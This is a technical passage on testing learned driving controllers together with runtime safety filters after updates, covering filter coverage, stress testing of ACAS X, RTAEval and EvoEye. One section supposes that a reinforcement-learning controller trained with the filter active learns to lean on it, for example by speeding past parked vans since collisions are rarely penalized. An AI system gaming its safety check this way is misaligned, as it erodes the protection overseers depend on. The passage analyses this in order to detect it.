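Testing an updated controller separately from the filter would take less work than testing them together, but it can underestimate crashes. Engineers would measure how often the new controller creates a hazard, then multiply that rate by the share of hazards the filter missed in earlier tests. This calculation predicted too few crashes both in the earlier invented example and in an experiment with a simulated car.

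### The case for separate tests

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) use one formula to combine a component's failure rate in tests with the share of failures that a runtime check detects (*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*). In their example, a neural network that recognizes stop signs is allowed to miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. They reserve 0.05% for uses outside the network's intended conditions, such as driving in another country, where they assume it always fails. That leaves about 0.15% for failures in tests.

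A runtime check relaxes this limit. Suppose 100,000 test images contain 200 failures, and the check detects 85 of them. We can then be 99.99% confident that its true detection rate is at least 30%, so the network is allowed to fail on up to 0.21% of the test images.

The 30% applies to the version of the network that produced those 200 failures. A retrained network makes different mistakes, and the check may detect more or fewer of them. Measuring the rate again with the same precision takes about 200 new failures, and finding them takes another 100,000 labelled images, or more if the new network fails less often.

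Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, also favour testing components separately, because they think a single statistical model of a whole driving system is infeasible. They estimate a component's reliability for each situation, such as rain at night. Their detector found 65% of people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

Separate figures for each situation help when the weather changes, but they too may no longer be accurate after retraining. Herd and colleagues tested a single component and left combinations to future work.

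### Five stages of one simulated driver

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether a filter keeps its coverage when the controller is trained further. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to drive a simulated car, and saved the network at five stages of training. The filter stayed the same throughout. It used conventional software to track obstacles with lidar, and braked when one was too close for the car's speed.

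Each of the five controllers drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four traffic levels and four sets of random events. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles in the town. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The researchers first ran each scenario without the filter and then replayed it with the filter.

The table gives the results with twice as many vehicles.

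| Training stage | Crashes per km, controller alone | Filter coverage | Crashes per km with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The stage 5 controller crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 controller when neither had the filter, but 18% more often when both had it. The stage 5 controller created 0.74 times as many hazards, but the share that the filter failed to prevent rose from 25% to 40%, or 1.6 times, so the crash rate was about 1.18 times as high (0.74 × 1.6).

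The same reversal occurred at all four traffic levels, although in the lightest traffic the combination was only 4% worse. The stage 5 controller with the filter crashed an average of 0.174 times per km across the four levels. Reusing the filter's coverage from stage 2 would have given a prediction of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

Terrosi and colleagues give no error margins. Each controller drove 600 trips per traffic level, with at most one crash per trip. Even if every trip had ended in a crash, a difference of 18% or more between two equally safe combinations would arise by chance about once in nine comparisons. The average over all traffic levels is stronger evidence, because stage 5 was 13% worse than stage 2 and a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 60 comparisons. The drop in coverage is too large to plausibly be due to chance. These estimates treat the trips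 as independent, although many shared a route.

### Why the filter became less effective

Terrosi and colleagues suggest that the controller learned during training to handle many of the hazards that the filter had been preventing, so that fewer hazards remained but a larger share of them were too hard for the filter. This fits Popov and Strigini's result that coverage is an average weighted by the controller's mix of hazards. The explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, because Terrosi and colleagues did not report which kinds of crash disappeared and which remained.

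Training doesn't always reduce the filter's coverage. Between stages 1 and 2, in the lightest traffic, coverage stayed at 76% while the crash rate of the controller alone fell from 0.95 to 0.50 per km. The crash rate of the controller and filter together therefore also fell by almost half.

The simulated car was also far from a real product, crashing every two to three kilometres without the filter even at stage 5. A mature controller makes mistakes much less often, and each update may change the mix of those mistakes either less or more than it did here. Terrosi and colleagues say the experiment proves that such reversals can happen but doesn't show how common they are. They propose repeating it with better-trained controllers and several training runs.

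The replays also left out crashes caused by the filter, which raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of its checks. At ten checks a second, that is one false alarm every 10 to 25 s on average. Braking that often on a real road would probably cause rear-end collisions, so the filter's benefit in this experiment is an upper limit.

### Searching the combined system

To find failures of the combination, engineers run the controller and the filter in the same simulation and treat both as the system under test. The search program then varies the filter's own problems along with the traffic:

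- how long the filter takes to respond
- when its sensor misses an object, and for how long
- when it detects an object that isn't there

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 24 m ahead of the example car, which is driving at 14 m/s. To avoid hitting her, the car has to start braking within 0.71 s. A search of the controller alone would report a failure if camera noise hides her for longer than that. With a filter that responds in 0.5 s, the car stops 3 m short of her, so the same camera noise does not cause a failure.

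The combined search has to make the lidar miss her as well. If the lidar scans ten times a second and misses her in the first three scans, the filter brakes after 0.8 s, and the car hits her at 4.1 m/s (15 km/h). Heavy spray can blind both sensors at once, so engineers have to include the correlation between their failures in the search's probabilities. Otherwise, the search will rate this collision as much less likely than it is.

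Testing the effect of false alarms requires a second car in the simulation, such as the one in the earlier example, which follows 15 m behind and whose driver reacts after 1.5 s. If the filter brakes at 7 m/s² for a phantom object and the car then holds its lower speed, the gap shrinks by 10.5 m for each second of braking. The search would find that phantoms lasting longer than 1.43 s cause a collision.

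A phantom obstacle in a single scan is enough to cause a collision if the filter keeps braking until the car has stopped, as a Simplex filter may. Testing the controller alone can't reveal this failure, and testing the filter alone would record only one false alarm.

### Stress testing ACAS X

Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to search for likely failures, was first used on a pilot and a collision avoidance system together. Airborne collision avoidance systems tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, typically 20 to 40 s before a possible collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed one such system, ACAS X, to replace the existing TCAS. ACAS X only issues instructions, so it works as a filter only if the pilot follows them.

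Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, during its development. They simulated two aircraft, each with its own sensors, ACAS X software and pilot. The two ACAS X systems exchanged messages to avoid sending both aircraft in the same vertical direction. A failure was a near mid-air collision, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically of each other.

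The starting positions came from a statistical model of radar recordings and were likely to bring the aircraft close together. The search program then chose how the pilots turned, accelerated, climbed and descended. The pilots began to follow the first instruction after 5 s and any later one after 3 s. From then on, they climbed or descended exactly as instructed, while the search still controlled their turns and speed.

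The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters. In the other 82, either no such collision was possible or the search missed it. Like other counts from guided searches, the 18% is not a failure rate in normal operation. Without such a search, a version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in about 1 in 5,700 of about 6 million simulated encounters, 20% fewer than TCAS.

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand and describe several kinds:

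- **The aircraft swapped heights during the pilot's delay.** ACAS X told the higher aircraft to climb, but by the time its pilot responded, it was the lower one and climbed toward the other. ACAS X reversed the instruction too late.
- **A pilot first flew against the instruction.** During the delay, the pilot manoeuvred hard in the wrong direction. ACAS X resolved most such cases, and the researchers consider them very rare in practice.
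- **The aircraft turned or descended unusually fast.** In one case, one aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended steeply.
- **A pilot suddenly flew toward the other aircraft.** The two were about to pass safely at different heights when one accelerated vertically toward the other.

The first kind of failure is the best reason to test the controller and the filter together. ACAS X gave the higher aircraft a reasonable instruction to climb, and the pilot followed it. The failure came from the pilot's 5 s delay in responding, which a test of the ACAS X software without a pilot would have left out.

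The search still covered only part of what can go wrong, because the sensors had no noise, the delays were fixed, and every pilot eventually complied. Lee and colleagues suggest adding random variation to the sensors and the pilots' responses in future work. If the search also controlled the delay, it could find the shortest delay that leads to a collision in each encounter.

### Comparing an update with the previous version

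Lee and colleagues also developed a version of the search for testing software updates. It simulates the old and new systems side by side, using the same random seeds for both. The reward is highest when the new system fails and the old one stays far from failure. As in ordinary adaptive stress testing, the reward is also higher for more likely events.

The paired search looks for differences between the two systems from the start. The simpler alternative is to search for failures of the new system and replay each one on the old system, but that can waste most of the search on failures that both systems share.

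Engineers could apply this search to a driving update by pairing the old and new controllers with the same filter. In the Terrosi experiment, this would have meant looking for trips in which the stage 5 controller crashed despite the filter and the stage 2 controller did not. The search can show that an update introduced a failure, but not whether the update made the car safer overall. For that, engineers also need the crash rate of each controller with the filter.

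### Recording when the filter takes over

*RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) is a tool for testing the rule that switches between a controller and its backup. It runs both controllers and the rule in a simulated scenario, then reports how often the rule switches, how long each controller is in use, how close the vehicle comes to danger and how long each decision takes.

The researchers compared two rules. One simulates a single future path and switches if that path is unsafe. The other calculates all paths the vehicle could take, which is more thorough but slower.

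| Scenario | Decision time, one path | Decision time, all paths |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 1 car | 0.07 ms | 1.7 ms |
| Ground collision avoidance, 1 aircraft | 6 ms | 48 ms |
| Building collision avoidance, 10 aircraft | 50 ms | 114 ms |

The simulation advanced in steps of 50 ms, so with ten aircraft the thorough rule took more than two steps to decide. In the tool's own simulator, the vehicles wait for the decision, so this delay appears in the report but can't cause a crash. To measure its effect, engineers have to add the measured time to the simulation as a delay.

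*RTAEval* runs user-written scenarios and doesn't search for failures, but a search program could use RTAEval's distance to danger as a score. Miller and colleagues left filters that adjust an action, such as barrier filters, to future work.

### Using search to improve a monitor

Engineers can also use search results to improve the runtime component. *EvoEye* uses them to improve a learned monitor that predicts whether Baidu's Apollo will crash within 3 s. The monitor reads the messages that pass between Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules.

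*EvoEye* searches for scenarios in which the monitor's predictions are wrong, rather than for crashes as an ordinary search does. It scores each simulated scenario by the average prediction error. If errors are large or vary a lot among similar scenarios, it usually tries another scenario nearby. Otherwise, it usually picks one at random from the whole range. After every 20 scenarios, it retrains the monitor on all the data and recalculates the scores.

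The researchers tested it on a highway where other cars cut in and at a junction without protected turns. They compared three ways of choosing new training scenarios, giving each six hours of simulation. The table gives the share of dangerous moments missed by the original monitor that the retrained monitor detected. They set the alarm threshold with a target of false alarms in 5% of safe moments.

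| How the new scenarios were chosen | Highway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.5% | 38.8% |
| Search for crashes (AV-Fuzzer) | 12.9% | 30.2% |
| Search for the monitor's errors (*EvoEye*) | 31.2% | 47.9% |

Searching for crashes was no better than choosing at random, probably because the monitor could already predict many of the crashes the search found. *EvoEye* raised the share of all dangerous moments detected in the test data from 49% to 56% on the highway and from 65% to 75% at the junction.

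These gains don't yet show that a car would crash less. The monitor raised alarms but didn't brake, and Apollo itself stayed the same. The monitor made 20 predictions a second, so a 5% false alarm rate means about one false alarm per second of safe driving. A 1% rate still means one every five seconds, which would make a filter that braked at every alarm unusable. With the threshold set for 1%, the retrained monitor detected only 32% of dangerous moments on the highway and 48% at the junction.

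The monitor also depends on the controller more than a lidar-based filter does. If Apollo doesn't detect a pedestrian, the messages the monitor reads won't include them. Updating Apollo can change those messages, so the monitor may need retraining after each update.

### Training the controller on the filter's alarms

Engineers can also train the controller on situations where the filter intervened for a good reason, because the controller handled them badly. Terrosi and colleagues asked whether this would reduce the filter's coverage even further, but did not test it.

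The invented example with 100 hazards shows why it might. The filter prevents 60 of the 100 crashes. Suppose engineers train the controller to handle all 60 of those hazards and nothing else changes. The controller now creates 40 hazards, and the filter prevents none of the resulting crashes. Coverage falls from 60% to zero, but the car crashes 40 times, as before.

The training is still useful, because the car no longer needs the filter in those 60 situations and is safer if the filter breaks down. But to reduce crashes, engineers have to work on the 40 hazards that the filter doesn't prevent. The filter's log may not contain them, so engineers have to find them in crash reports or by searching the combined system.

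A different problem can arise if the filter is active while the controller learns. Suppose the controller learns by trial and error, with a reward for fast progress and a penalty for collisions. If the filter prevents most collisions, the controller is rarely penalized. It may learn to pass parked vans faster, because this earns more reward as long as the filter usually brakes in time. However, the higher speed leaves the filter less room to stop the car.

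Engineers can test whether a controller has come to rely on the filter by switching the filter off and comparing the controller with one trained without a filter. It probably relies on the filter if it crashes more often than the other controller, or if the filter is in control for a growing share of the time. Penalizing each intervention during training would discourage this reliance, but it would also penalize the controller for the filter's false alarms, which could teach it to brake for harmless objects.

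### What to retest after an update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to measure the safety of the controller and filter together after every change to a learned controller. Some earlier evidence remains valid.

| Evidence | After an update of the controller |
|---|---|
| Proof that the filter keeps the vehicle in its safe set | Still valid for any controller, as long as the assumptions hold |
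| Filter's response time | Measure again if the filter shares a computer with the controller |
| Filter's coverage | Measure again on the new controller's hazards |
| False alarm rate | Measure again, because the controller may drive closer to obstacles |
| Failures found by search | Replay the old ones and search the new combination |
| Learned monitor that reads the controller's messages | Test again and probably retrain |

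A new controller can change how often the assumptions behind the filter's safety proof fail, for example by driving faster past parked vans, so the proof isn't enough by itself.

Random testing takes the most simulation when crashes are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the controller and filter together crash in fewer than 1 of 100,000 runs, engineers need about 300,000 random runs without a crash, by the rule of three. At 3.6 minutes per run, the average in the AV-Fuzzer tests, this takes 18,000 hours of simulation, which is 750 days on one computer or 18 hours on a thousand.

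Testing the controller and the filter separately seems to require far fewer runs, about 3,300 instead of 300,000. To show that the controller creates a hazard in fewer than 1 of 1,000 runs, engineers would need about 3,000 runs without a hazard. To show that the filter prevents at least 99% of hazards, they would need about 300 hazards without a crash.

However, the 300 hazards must be typical of the new controller. If that controller creates one hazard per 1,000 runs, collecting 300 by random simulation takes about 300,000 runs, as many as testing the combination directly. Fewer runs are enough only if the hazards are reused from an older controller or come from a search that doesn't produce them in their natural proportions.

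Importance sampling and adaptive splitting can reduce the number of runs needed to test the controller and filter together, but they may miss a failure region. Engineers can also run the fastest tests first. Replaying old failures takes minutes or hours and may be enough to reject an update. If the update passes, engineers can run a paired search against the previous version to look for new failures. Only updates that pass both tests need the full set of random runs.
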